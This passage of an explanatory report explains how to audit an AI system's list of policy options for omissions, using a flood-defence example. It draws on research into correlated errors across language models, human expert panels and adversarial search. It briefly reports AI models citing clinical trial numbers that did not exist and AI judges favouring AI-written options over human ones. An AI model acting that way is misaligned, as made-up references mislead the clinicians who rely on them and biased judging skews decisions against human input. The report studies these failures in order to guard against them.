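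A later measure, "diversity coverage", also accounts for quality. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the summed quality of the distinct answers divided by the highest total that the same number of answers could reach. If engineers rated M's eight options at 44 points out of a possible 80, its diversity coverage would be 55%. The measure doesn't require a complete list of options, because the denominator is a perfect score and not an actual set of answers. For the same reason, it can't detect omissions. Eight excellent drainage projects would score close to 100% even if buyouts were missing.

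### What an omission costs

A council mostly wants to know whether it would have done better with the missing option in front of it. If each option x has a value v(x), and the council picks the most valuable option it sees, the loss from exclusion is

L = max(0, best v(x) among the excluded options − best v(y) on the menu).

The floor at zero is there because a missing option that is worse than the best one on the menu costs the council nothing.

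Suppose a reference list has ten flood options, with invented values for the damage each would prevent, less its cost, in millions of dollars:

| Option | Value | On menu X | On menu Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy out the lowest-lying houses | 40 | no | yes |
| Raise the levee | 25 | yes | no |
| Dig storm-water basins | 22 | yes | no |
| Enlarge the storm drains | 18 | yes | no |
| Ban new building on the flood plain | 15 | yes | no |
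| Require raised floors | 12 | yes | no |
| Install pumps | 10 | yes | yes |
| Set up a warning service | 9 | yes | yes |
| Fit backflow valves | 8 | yes | no |
| Lay permeable paving | 3 | yes | yes |

Menu X covers 90% of the list and menu Y covers 40%. A council with menu X picks the levee, worth $25 million, and misses buyouts, worth $40 million, so it loses $15 million. A council with menu Y picks buyouts and loses nothing, although it never saw six of the ten options. The original menu M has the levee but not buyouts, so a council using it also loses $15 million, provided no other excluded option is worth more than buyouts. An option that nobody listed could make the true loss larger.

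The formula assumes that the council picks one option. A city with $60 million may be able to afford several, and their values can't just be added together, because pumps are worth less behind a higher levee. In that case, the auditor should compare the best package the city could afford from all the options with the best it could afford without the excluded ones.

Errors in the estimated values tend to inflate the reported loss, because the formula takes the highest estimate among the excluded options. Suppose the city correctly values the levee at $25 million, and ten excluded options are each worth $25 million too. If their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of $10 million, the highest will average about $40 million. The audit would then report an average loss of about $15 million when the real loss is zero. Each additional option adds another chance of an overestimate,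 so someone who has not seen the first estimate should value the leading excluded option again before the council relies on the figure.

### Whose values

A single value for each option also doesn't show how gains and losses differ between households. Suppose the second estimate values buyouts at $24 million instead of $40 million. The levee is now slightly better for the city as a whole, so the loss from exclusion is zero. But 1,000 of the city's 10,000 households are by the river. The levee is worth $2,500 to every household, while buyouts are worth $15,000 to each riverside household and $1,000 to each of the others. If the levee is the best option on the menu for the riverside households, leaving out buyouts costs them $12,500 each, a loss that doesn't show up in the city-wide average.

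The auditor should therefore compute the loss separately for each affected group, using that group's own values. Even then, the result can hide disagreement within a group, because some riverside owners want to leave and others would refuse any price. Deciding how to weigh the groups against each other is the council's job, and an auditor who averages their losses makes that decision for the council without disclosing it.

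Automatic quality scores have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues rated open-ended answers with a reward model, an AI model that scores how good an answer is, and Liu and colleagues used the same one. One model's scores can't show that an answer is very good for some readers and useless to others, and AI judges can favour options that an AI wrote. Residents and engineers should set the values for a menu of flood options, even if software does the calculations.

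### Which measures to report together

Novelty needs a quality check because bad answers can also be novel. A rival that proposed ten absurd flood measures would have a novelty of 100%. Real models can also give varied but weaker answers. Among the twenty models that Zhang and colleagues tested, most of them released in 2024, the small Llama-3.2-1B gave the highest number of distinct answers, 6.74 out of ten. But it scored only 2.81 on their utility measure, which gives repeated answers zero and rates the rest for quality. Gemma-2-2B gave fewer distinct answers, 5.66, but scored 4.63.

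Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in answers to real user questions. When they used one model for every question, the one with the best overall record, they got 42.6 distinct answers per question and a diversity coverage of 23.8%. When they instead chose the best of 18 models for each question in hindsight, they got 38.8 distinct answers per question, but diversity coverage rose to 33.0% because the answers were better.

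Le Bronnec and Yokota found a similar result when they checked validity with a program instead of an AI judge. They picked the five configurations whose outputs varied most on the surface and measured how far these fell short of the best configuration's coverage of useful results. The average shortfall was 11.0%, ranging from 3.2% for finding bugs to 25.0% for repairing software, where none of the five was among the true top five for coverage.

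Novelty should therefore appear next to the share of each rival's options that passed screening. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) combines the two by dividing the number of valid, distinct outputs by the total number of outputs. If the upstream dam was the only option the engineers lost in screening, 12 of their 13 passed, so impossible suggestions don't explain their high novelty. Poor suggestions still could, so the council also needs the options' values.

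A useful report for the flood council would first name the six confirmed exclusions and the category that M lacks. It would then give M's coverage of the rivals' options, separately for the five that both rivals named and the twelve that only one named, with the range under the finer and coarser matching rules. After that, it would give the loss from exclusion for each group of residents, with its margin of error. If nobody can put even rough values on the options, the auditor should leave the loss blank, because coverage doesn't measure loss.

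## Are other AI models independent enough to serve as rivals?

The cheapest way to get a rival set is to ask another AI model, but that model may miss the same options as the audited system. In the flood example, the rival AI model listed four of the ten candidate exclusions and the engineers listed eight. An audit with only the AI rival would have missed the hospital, the electricity substation and the low bridge. Two lists show positive dependence when they include and omit the same options more often than chance would produce.

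Positive dependence does not invalidate an omission that a rival model reveals. If another model lists buyouts and the council's menu doesn't, the menu is missing that option, however similar the two systems are. If three other models add no new options, the result is harder to interpret, because the menu may be nearly complete or all four systems may have the same gap. Positive dependence also distorts estimates of how many options all the sources missed.

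### Why models might leave out the same options

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, much of it from the public web. The developers then tune this base model to follow instructions, using examples of good answers and later ratings or rewards. Models from different companies could acquire the same gaps at either stage, because their pretraining text overlaps and because similar tuning may train them to give similar kinds of helpful answers. Developers also train new models partly on the output of older ones, which can reproduce the older models' gaps.

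In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) investigated at what stage of tuning the similarity begins. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from four open models at successive stages. Each model's answers were already very similar to one another after it had learned from example answers, before any training on ratings or rewards, and the later stages added little to the similarity.

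The researchers then tried to change a model's most common answers. They tuned a Llama base model on about a thousand examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. The tuned model didn't pick up that comparison, and 48% of its metaphors still compared time to a river. When the added example used the comparison that the model already used most often, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers, depending on the topic. The model picked up an implausible comparison only when the researchers included five to seven copies of it.

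Base models from three developers also converged without tuning when the prompt began like a chatbot's reply ("Sure! Happy to help"). All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. They differed on time, which Llama usually compared to a river and the other two to a thief.

Much of the similarity therefore seems to come from pretraining, and models with different tuning could still share it. But these experiments covered only metaphors on five topics, and Fortier and colleagues did not trace the cause in the training text. In a preliminary check, they could not predict which comparison a model used most just from how often it appeared in that text. If an AI's list of flood options leaves out buyouts, the predominance of levees in writing about floods may be only part of the reason.

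Fortier and colleagues discuss training models on other models' output, citing earlier research in which models trained repeatedly on generated text gradually lost their rarer answers. Those are the answers an auditor most wants from a rival. Companies keep many training details private, so outsiders can't tell how much this affects commercial models.

### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its re-analysis

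*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) took 100 open-ended questions from real conversations with a chatbot, had 25 models answer each one 50 times, and used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated questions.

Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers to each question and picked out the 50 that were most alike. On average, those 50 came from about eight models, whereas they would all have come from one if every model answered in its own distinct way. The answers to a request for a metaphor about time formed two clusters when plotted, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

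Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same question will have similar embeddings because they share a topic, a vocabulary and a format, so comparing them with answers to unrelated questions proves little. As a stricter baseline, they proposed pairs of answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To find such pairs in the original study's data, they sorted the answers once with a clustering algorithm and once with an AI model that read the text. The original study had treated a similarity above 0.8 as convergence, but 32% of the different-idea pairs exceeded that level when the algorithm sorted the answers, and 20% did when the AI model sorted them. A score above 0.8 therefore can't show that two answers contain the same idea.

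Part of the effect remains under this test. In the original study, 61% of answer pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs that expressed different ideas. But the 61% figure comes from repeated answers by the same model, so it is better evidence about asking the audited system again than about asking a rival. The figure of eight models is also hard to interpret. It lies between one, which completely distinct models would give, and about 22, which would be the average if the answers gave no clue to which model wrote them.

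The best remaining evidence about different models comes from the metaphors they write. Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each write 50 metaphors about time, then used an AI model to label what each answer compared time to. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared it to a river. The same method found a river in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from the original study. A weaver appeared in only 13.6% of the new answers and 3.3% of the old ones, so the description of two clusters, river and weaver, was wrong, but a single answer does dominate across companies. Time is an extreme case, however, since it was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested.

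Of the 37 different comparisons in the 750 answers, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors instead of one. Models that agree on their first answer may therefore differ further down a list, which is encouraging for an auditor because the flood audit asks for up to fifteen options. But most of the answers with several metaphors came from five of the 15 models, so this may not hold for every rival.

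Neither study measured how varied human answers would be, and people might also give similar answers, since they have compared time to a river since antiquity. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) provides a human comparison for 23 models in 13 languages. Different people's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.657, and most pairs of different models were more alike than that. Some of the gap could reflect style, since people probably vary more than models in answer length and phrasing.

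Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, checked whether style explained a similar gap. They found that GPT-4's ideas for new products were much more alike than students' ideas were. After they rephrased all the ideas, 80% to 90% of the gap remained, so the difference lay mostly in the ideas themselves, at least for this one model from 2023.

### Wrong answers in common

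Other researchers have used questions with known answers to test whether models err independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options.

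Using models from different companies reduced shared errors less than one might expect. After adjusting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about two percentage points more often than models from different companies. In a larger set of open models, the difference was about seven points. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

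Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which comes closer to the problem of omitted options. Each firm used a randomly chosen AI model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When AI models did the ranking, about 20% got none. These applicants resemble options missing from every rival's list, although some may have been unsuited to the job.

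Models' errors seem even more closely related in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of a yes on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. He defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

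The figure is much weaker evidence than it looks. Every model's error on a question includes the same outcome, so the errors correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. If half the questions resolved yes, the errors of three people guessing random numbers between 0 and 1 would have pairwise correlations of 0.75.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, dealt with a similar problem more carefully. They gave 15 open models 529 questions requiring a rough estimate of a quantity. All the models tended to guess too high for small quantities and too low for large ones, which by itself makes their errors correlate. After the researchers removed this trend, two models' average errors on the same question still correlated at roughly 0.60 to 0.69. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. Combining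 five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with using copies of one model, but no combination beat the most accurate model.

All of this evidence is indirect. Shared errors make shared omissions from option lists plausible, but they can't show how common those omissions are. A model that gets a multiple-choice question wrong has seen the right answer and picked another, while a system that omits buyouts was never shown them as an option. Some questions also include a tempting wrong option that would mislead people too, so shared errors need not come from anything peculiar to AI. And a model gives only one answer to a closed question, while a list can include its tenth idea.

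### Why a union of lists can gain where a vote loses

The effect of shared errors depends on how the auditor combines the answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A majority vote of the models was right on 84.3% of the questions, which beat eleven of the models but not the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 90.5%. If models with these accuracies had erred independently, a majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues attribute the shortfall to shared mistakes, since models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

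Adding more models doesn't solve the problem of correlated errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that, under a simple statistical model of these errors, the combined answer has a minimum error rate however many models take part. If every model is 80% accurate and the underlying correlation is 0.5, the error rate can't fall below about 12%.

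In the Colombian test, at least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. A union keeps every answer that any model gave, including right answers that a vote would discard because only two models gave them. Similarly, if the auditor in the flood audit kept only the options on at least two of the three lists, buyouts would be the only one of the six confirmed exclusions left, because the other five each appear on a single list.

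The 98.4% doesn't show that the models collectively know Colombian law, because with four options per question, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time. Flood options are different because the question doesn't supply four answers to guess from, but a long combined list will still include impractical or useless options.

A union is therefore useful only if someone can screen it. Manrique and colleagues point out that no automatic rule could recover the right answer from the disagreeing models without supervision. In the flood audit, engineers can judge removable barriers once a list mentions them, even if they would not have thought of that option themselves. Dependence between the models still reduces how much each new list adds, but a new list can't remove an option that an earlier one found.

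### Making AI rivals less alike

One remedy is to use models from several developers. Terwiesch and colleagues tested this on lists of product ideas, measuring the average difference between ideas in a set of 100. A set with 25 ideas from each of four companies' models scored 0.763, compared with 0.682 to 0.756 for the four models on their own and 0.773 for the students.

Mixing developers therefore protected against choosing a repetitive model but barely improved on the most varied one. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and average difference is a flawed measure of variety. The test may also understate the benefit for an audit, because the researchers kept the total at 100 ideas, while an auditor adds each rival's list to the others. In a separate experiment, coverage kept rising as they increased the number of AI ideas from 100 to 1,000. It almost reached the human level, but some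 kinds of ideas that students had remained hard for the AI to produce.

An auditor can't reliably tell which models will differ by looking at who developed them. On the Colombian questions, Claude Opus 4.5 resembled Gemini more than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Manrique and colleagues found that models grouped by ability rather than by company. Turkmen and colleagues recommend choosing each additional model for the information it adds to those already chosen, not just for its accuracy. They tested this on questions with two possible answers, but an auditor could adapt it to lists. The auditor would try several models on past decisions with well-documented options, then keep the models that add the largest number of valid options to those listed by the audited system and the other rivals.

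A single model can also produce more varied lists if the prompt changes. Terwiesch and colleagues got more varied ideas from GPT-4o by giving it either different personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, or practical constraints, such as a product that folds flat to fit in an envelope. Adding a random Shakespeare sonnet to the prompt had a much smaller effect, so the added material probably has to be relevant to the task.

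The evidence on personas is mixed. Terwiesch and colleagues also re-analysed ideas that GPT-4 had produced for another research team, and found that random personas made the ideas more alike in all four comparisons, with average similarity rising from 0.47 to 0.56 in one of them. For the flood question, constraints may be more promising. Asking for measures that need no construction would at least stop a model from filling its list with levees and drains.

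Directly asking for unusual answers seems to help less than one would expect from the similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompt, including one that told the model to consider what most language models would write and then choose something else. All five raised the embedding-based measures of diversity. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the AI labeller could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance, and the share of answers the labeller could not classify roughly doubled.

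Special prompts, such as those that add constraints or ask for unusual options, also break the rule that every source should receive the same question. The auditor can give the rivals the standard question first, then the special prompts, and record which prompt produced each option. If an option appears only under a special prompt, the auditor should also try that prompt on the audited system, because the audited system may have left the option out due to the prompt rather than a difference between the models.

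Giving the rivals different documents addresses the problem more directly, since models that learned from the same text may lack the same facts. The evidence for this is indirect. Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o propose new solutions to problems that students had identified, which was particularly effective at making the ideas more varied. In the Colombian test, two of the ten hardest questions depended on a government resolution whose text was not in the prompt, and a third concerned a 2024 court ruling that probably came too late for the models' training data. For each of these three questions, at most one of the 15 models answered correctly. Adding another model without the documents would probably not have helped.

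For the flood audit, one model could read the hospital's emergency plan, another the city's insurance claims, and a third the city's bridge maintenance records. The third model might propose replacing the low bridge that traps debris. As with the engineers' local knowledge, the auditor should record that the audited system never saw these documents. Somebody also has to know which records are worth reading, and the records won't include problems that nobody wrote down.

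## What do human expert panels find that AI models miss?

People who live or work with a problem may know things that no document records. A nurse, for example, may remember which door the water came through when the hospital last flooded. In direct comparisons, people and AI models each supply answers that the other misses. Most of these comparisons tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the gaps have probably changed since.

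### Diagnoses that one side missed

The largest comparison comes from medicine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors and trainees practise diagnosis. Physicians had submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. For each case, the researchers asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to list the five most likely diagnoses. The case's author and an editorial board had already decided the correct diagnosis, so the researchers could check which lists contained it.

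The physicians answered separately. To simulate a panel, the researchers merged five physicians' answers into one ranked list and counted its top five entries. The ranges in the table cover the five models, and the last column follows from the share of cases each source missed.

| Who missed the diagnosis | Share of cases missed | Second source | Second source's success in those cases | Second source's success in all cases |
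|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI model | 34–54% | One physician | 30–38% | 51% |
| One AI model | 34–54% | Five physicians | 55–65% | 78% |
| One physician | 49% | One AI model | 31–51% | 46–66% |
| Five physicians | 22% | One AI model | 17–32% | 46–66% |

One physician listed about a third of the diagnoses that a model had missed, and five physicians together listed more than half. A model helped a single physician about as much, but it listed fewer than a third of the diagnoses that five physicians had missed.

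If physicians and models missed diagnoses independently, the last two columns would match. Instead, a physician who found the answer in 51% of all cases found it in only 30% to 38% of the cases that a model had missed. Physicians and models therefore tend to miss the same cases too, probably because some cases are hard for everyone. A panel still seems more independent of a model than a second model would be. Zöller and colleagues found that the models' top diagnoses agreed with each other more often than with the physicians', especially when both were wrong.

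The comparison is slightly unfair to the physicians, who could stop after one diagnosis while the models had to give five. A physician may have "missed" some diagnoses only because their list was shorter.

The researchers also counted every distinct diagnosis that anyone gave, right or wrong, after matching the wording to a standard medical vocabulary. Of the 18,130 diagnoses, people named 9,218 and the models named 14,251. Both named 5,339, so the models never gave 42% of the diagnoses that people named. Most of these were probably not useful, since the correct answers to all the cases included only 1,610 distinct diagnoses. The totals also pool thousands of cases, so they don't measure how much two lists for the same patient overlap.

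### Treatments and policy proposals

A case on that platform usually has one correct diagnosis. Cancer treatment is somewhat closer to the situation of a flooding city, which has many reasonable options. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Decision Support in Personalized Oncology*, Benary, Wang and colleagues (2023) invented ten patients whose tumours had 59 genetic changes between them, mostly outside the standard guidelines. For each patient, an expert physician and four language models listed treatments that might target those changes.

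The experts listed a median of four treatments per patient, and the models' medians ranged from three to thirteen. But when the researchers pooled the models' treatments that came with a reference to a trial or paper, the pool contained only 34% of the experts' treatments. These results are out of date because the models were from 2023 or earlier. A newer version of ChatGPT, which the researchers tried after the main study, agreed better with the experts.

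The experts' lists were also incomplete. The hospital's tumour board, a group of specialists who review difficult cancers, identified two useful options that only the models had listed. One was a hormone-blocking treatment for a salivary gland cancer. The expert hadn't suggested it because the case file lacked the tissue test needed to show whether it was suitable. The expert had apparently screened it out, although "run the test, then consider this treatment" would have been a reasonable entry. A flood engineer might likewise leave out storm-water basins because nobody has tested the soil.

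The models' extra options also included many poor ones. *Precision Oncology in Non-small Cell Lung Cancer* (2025) describes an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 suggested more therapies than the guidelines did for 70% of the test cases, and 23% of its suggestions did not agree with the guidelines. Disagreement with one expert's list is weaker evidence against an option than disagreement with guidelines, because experts also disagree with each other. Benary and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own standard.

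Policy proposals are the closest match to the flood menu. In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025) removed the recommendations from ten research papers on Chinese social security and asked GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to write new ones from the rest of each paper. Three experts ranked the models' proposals and the original authors' without being told who had written which. DeepSeek-R1 came first for nine papers and the human authors for one. GPT-4o came last for nine.

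Ke and colleagues set out the proposals for two papers side by side but did not calculate an overlap. One paper concerned social insurance for delivery riders and couriers. Its human authors proposed a longer minimum contribution period for pensions and better outpatient insurance, both of which DeepSeek-R1 left out. DeepSeek-R1 proposed rewards for workers who keep up their contributions and self-service terminals at delivery depots, which the human authors did not mention. The other paper concerned families caring for disabled older people. Its human authors wanted policy to support the whole family and to step in before a crisis, but GPT-4o's proposals included neither idea.

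Some of these omissions depend on how the researchers grouped the proposals. The second comparison records "direct economic support" as missing from the human authors' list, although that list includes subsidies for caregivers. In the first comparison, the human authors have no entry under four headings, but two of these, a timetable and a feasibility assessment, are not separate policy options.

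The models also read the human researchers' evidence and description of the problem before proposing anything, so they didn't have to notice the problem themselves. Anyone writing a competing list of flood options would not get that help. Academics who end a paper with recommendations are also probably not trying to list every option.

The experts thought DeepSeek-R1's proposals were more specific and innovative than the researchers', but would cost more, be riskier and meet more resistance. A human panel may therefore be as useful for judging what a city could carry out as for adding options.

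### Do models recall more and people choose better?

Results like these suggest a division of labour in which models propose many options and people select among them. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz, 2025) reached that conclusion from an experiment with 199 business-school students and 60 runs of GPT-4.

Each participant read two stories. In one, a doctor destroys a tumour by aiming several weak beams of radiation at it from different angles. In the other, shipwrecked sailors praise dolphins for pushing them towards land, but the sailors whom dolphins pushed out to sea never returned to tell their story. The participant then tackled one of two business problems. One was how to supply a factory when no single transport route has enough capacity, which the radiation story helps solve. The other was why a training scheme could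 impress the volunteers who finished it and then fail when the company made it compulsory, which the dolphin story helps explain.

After a hint that one of the stories might help, GPT-4 always named the right story. Students named it only 26% of the time for the beams story and 39% for the dolphins story. But 67% or 75% of the stories students named were right, depending on which story was the right one, compared with about half of those GPT-4 named.

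GPT-4's perfect recall with the hint is less impressive than it sounds, because it named both stories in 29 of 30 runs. Anyone who always names both of two stories will have perfect recall and be right half the time. Without the hint, GPT-4 never said it had used either story, while a few students did. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect a model to recall more than people when nobody supplies the possibilities.

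The evidence that people select better is also modest. When judging whether a story applied, students were right 57% of the time for the beams and 63% for the dolphins, while someone who never named a story would have scored 50%. Students also missed the right story more than half the time, so a single human screener could easily discard good options.

### What people leave off their own lists

People can leave out things they already know and care about. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list their objectives for a decision of their own. An objective is something a person wants from a decision, such as learning new skills from a summer internship, rather than an option to choose. The researchers then showed the students a longer list they had prepared, and the students ticked every objective that mattered to them and marked the ones they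 had already written down.

In one study, 28 students looking for internships had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder partway through. They later ticked an average of 14.8 objectives but had written down only 6.8 of them. They rated the objectives they had missed nearly as important as the rest, with an average of 6.8 compared with 7.4 on a nine-point scale. In another study, 70 students on an executive course listed their objectives for choosing a business school, and 35% left out the one they later ranked first.

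To check whether the internship students were rating carelessly, the researchers added an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees. Its average rating was only 2.9, so the students weren't giving everything a high score. Seeing the printed list may still have led some of them to tick and value objectives they hadn't cared about before.

People often find options by thinking about what they want. An engineer who doesn't think about keeping the hospital open during a flood has little reason to propose flood-proofing it. But nobody in these studies listed options, so the results don't show that a flood panel will miss half of the good ones.

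In a follow-up, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, asked students why they had missed so many of their objectives for choosing a poster. Of the 78 who gave usable explanations, 49% described thinking too narrowly and 36% said they had not thought hard enough. The researchers then tested several remedies on more important decisions. People listed more objectives when the researchers gave them category names to organise their objectives under, or challenged them to do better and warned that important objectives were missing. Neither remedy lowered the quality of the lists. Other remedies, such as showing a few sample objectives, helped less.

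### Designing the panel

The five-physician lists provide some support for the rule that panel members write their lists alone before they meet, since those physicians had answered separately. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) also cites earlier research in which pooling independent diagnoses improved accuracy in a range of settings. Neither result shows whether pooling separate answers works better than talking first.

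More importantly, separate lists show who thought of what. If five engineers talk first and hand in one list, the auditor can't tell whether all five thought of buyouts or one did and the others agreed. A junior engineer may also keep quiet about an option her boss dislikes. The panel can still meet afterwards, as long as the auditor marks any options that come out of the discussion.

Zöller and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they added physicians, but the first few additions helped most. Groups in which one of the two best models replaced a physician also did better than all-physician groups of the same size. Because experts' fees can limit the size of a panel, it seems sensible to use a small panel alongside other AI models instead of spending the whole budget on more experts.

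Once the members have finished their first lists, the auditor can apply the two remedies for omitted objectives, although nobody has shown here that they work equally well for options:

- Tell each member that lists like this usually lack important items, and ask for five more.
- Offer broad headings, such as drainage, buildings, land use and warnings, and ask for anything that belongs under them.

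The headings shouldn't come from the audited system's menu, or the panel will miss the same options. As with special prompts for rival AI systems, the auditor should record which options appeared only after these requests, and try the same requests on the audited system. Members should include options that depend on a missing fact, and name that fact. The tumour board would then have seen the salivary-gland treatment, with a note about the test.

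If narrow thinking often causes omissions, five river engineers on a flood panel may all miss the same options. A panel with a drainage engineer, an emergency planner, a housing officer, an insurance assessor and an ecologist might miss fewer. This benefit is plausible but untested, because none of these studies varied the mix of professions.

The panel also needs residents, because an engineer can only guess at their objectives. Someone who lost a car in the last flood might suggest opening the school's hilltop car park whenever the city issues a flood warning. Residents don't need to know what an option costs, since the screening comes later. The panel should include tenants as well as owners, because a buyout pays the landlord and may leave the tenant looking for somewhere to live.

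### Keeping a record of AI use

A panel is no longer an independent source if its members get their options from the same AI models. If all five members first ask the audited system for ideas, the panel may add few options to the system's list because it is repeating that list.

Some people will use AI even in a study designed to compare them with it. Puranam and colleagues removed two participants who had pasted in answers from a language model, and others may have reworded a model's answers. The auditor should ask panel members to write their first lists without AI. If they use it later, they should record the model, the version, the question they asked and the options it gave.

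If a rival model lists buyouts and an engineer copies them from that model, buyouts are still a candidate exclusion, but the auditor has only one source for them. The auditor should also ask about routine use, because an engineer who has planned flood defences with the audited system for two years may have come to leave out the same options, and a record of one afternoon wouldn't show that.

### Who should judge the excluded options

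After the panel and the rival models have added their options, somebody has to decide which ones the council should spend time on. An AI judge would be cheap, but it may treat the panel's options differently from those another AI wrote.

In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 307 two-option moral dilemmas and added two alternatives to each. One was a compromise that kept something from both sides. The other reframed the conflict, for example by bringing in someone left out of the original options. People wrote the alternatives for 164 dilemmas and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Human participants and 15 AI models then chose among the four options.

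People chose one of the added alternatives 60.4% of the time when a person had written them and 62.2% when GPT-5 had. The 15 models, on average, chose one 41.0% of the time when a person had written them and 82.0% when GPT-5 had. GPT-5 favouring its own work would not fully explain this gap, because the open models, which came from other developers, had a similar gap of 40.6 percentage points, compared with 45.1 for GPT-5.

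Choi and colleagues caution that this difference is descriptive, not causal, because people and GPT-5 wrote options for different dilemmas. For instance, the original options may have been less attractive in the dilemmas GPT-5 wrote for. That alone should also have raised the human rate, which barely changed, but people and models could react differently to the same dilemmas. The researchers also say they can't rule out that the models share a preference for text written in an AI's style.

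The models may also have been responding partly to quality. In a separate test, Choi and colleagues compared alternatives that people and three models had written for the same dilemmas. Evaluators preferred GPT-5's reframed alternatives in 67.7% of comparisons and the human ones in 23.7%. On feasibility alone, the two were almost equal, at 43.8% and 43.0%. The test covered only the quality of individual alternatives, so it doesn't show which source would leave out fewer options.

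An auditor shouldn't use AI judges to decide which exclusions matter until someone has tested them on options written for the same decisions. In the flood audit, only the engineers listed the hospital, the substation and the low bridge. An AI judge that favors AI-written text could rank these options low, and the council would then gain little from its panel.

Human judges can be biased too. In 43 responses, members of Benary and colleagues' tumour board chose the human expert's list 37 times and an AI-generated list six times. They were not told the sources, but they could guess them. When they rated how likely each list was to come from an AI, from 0 (unlikely) to 10, the median scores were 7.5 and 8 for the AI lists and 2 for the human list. The experts who wrote the human lists also belonged to the board, so the judges may have preferred a familiar way of working. They also had good reasons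 to doubt the AI lists, since 27 of the 85 trial numbers that ChatGPT supplied did not exist.

Hiding the names is therefore not enough. Someone should also check the references and rewrite every option in the same plain form before anyone judges it. Ke and colleagues turned the human authors' paragraphs into bullet points to match the models' format, but they used DeepSeek-R1, one of the models being compared, for the first draft. People checked that the meaning was unchanged, but the wording may still have become more like DeepSeek-R1's. It would be safer for a person with no list in the audit to do the rewriting.

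Nobody should judge an option they proposed. Engineers from outside the panel can check whether an option breaks one of the city's stated limits, and residents who wrote no list can say how much it would be worth to them. Each option should have at least two judges, and the council should also receive the rejected options, with the reasons for rejecting them. If the engineers think the hilltop car park is too small to matter and the residents want it anyway, the council can read both opinions and decide.

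## What can adversarial search find that a second list cannot?

Ten of the 22 entries on the flood audit's two rival lists were options the council already had. To avoid this repetition, an adversarial searcher, which can be a person or an AI system, first reads the audited menu (M). The searcher earns a reward only for naming an option that is not in M, that respects the limits in the original question, and that judges prefer to the best option in M.

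The council should set the judges' criteria before the search begins, such as damage prevented, cost and disruption to residents. Each judge then compares short descriptions of the searcher's option and the best option on the menu (say, the levee), written in the same format, without knowing which is which. If the judges prefer the searcher's option, the council has evidence that the menu left out a better option. A difference between two lists can't show this by itself, because the missing options may all be worse than the levee.

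A searcher can also use the menu for clues about where to look. M includes a rule requiring raised floors in new houses. A searcher who notices the word "new" might propose grants for raising existing houses, an option missing from all three lists.

Ordinary readers can easily miss restrictions like this. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes a task in which business users reviewed an AI's analysis of how to increase sales. The AI had kept each input, such as advertising spending, within its past range. Every participant missed this restriction, even though noticing it took no technical skill and spending more than ever before on advertising is an obvious strategy. The researchers suggest that people may struggle to imagine alternatives to an AI's decisions or overlook a decision buried in a paragraph.

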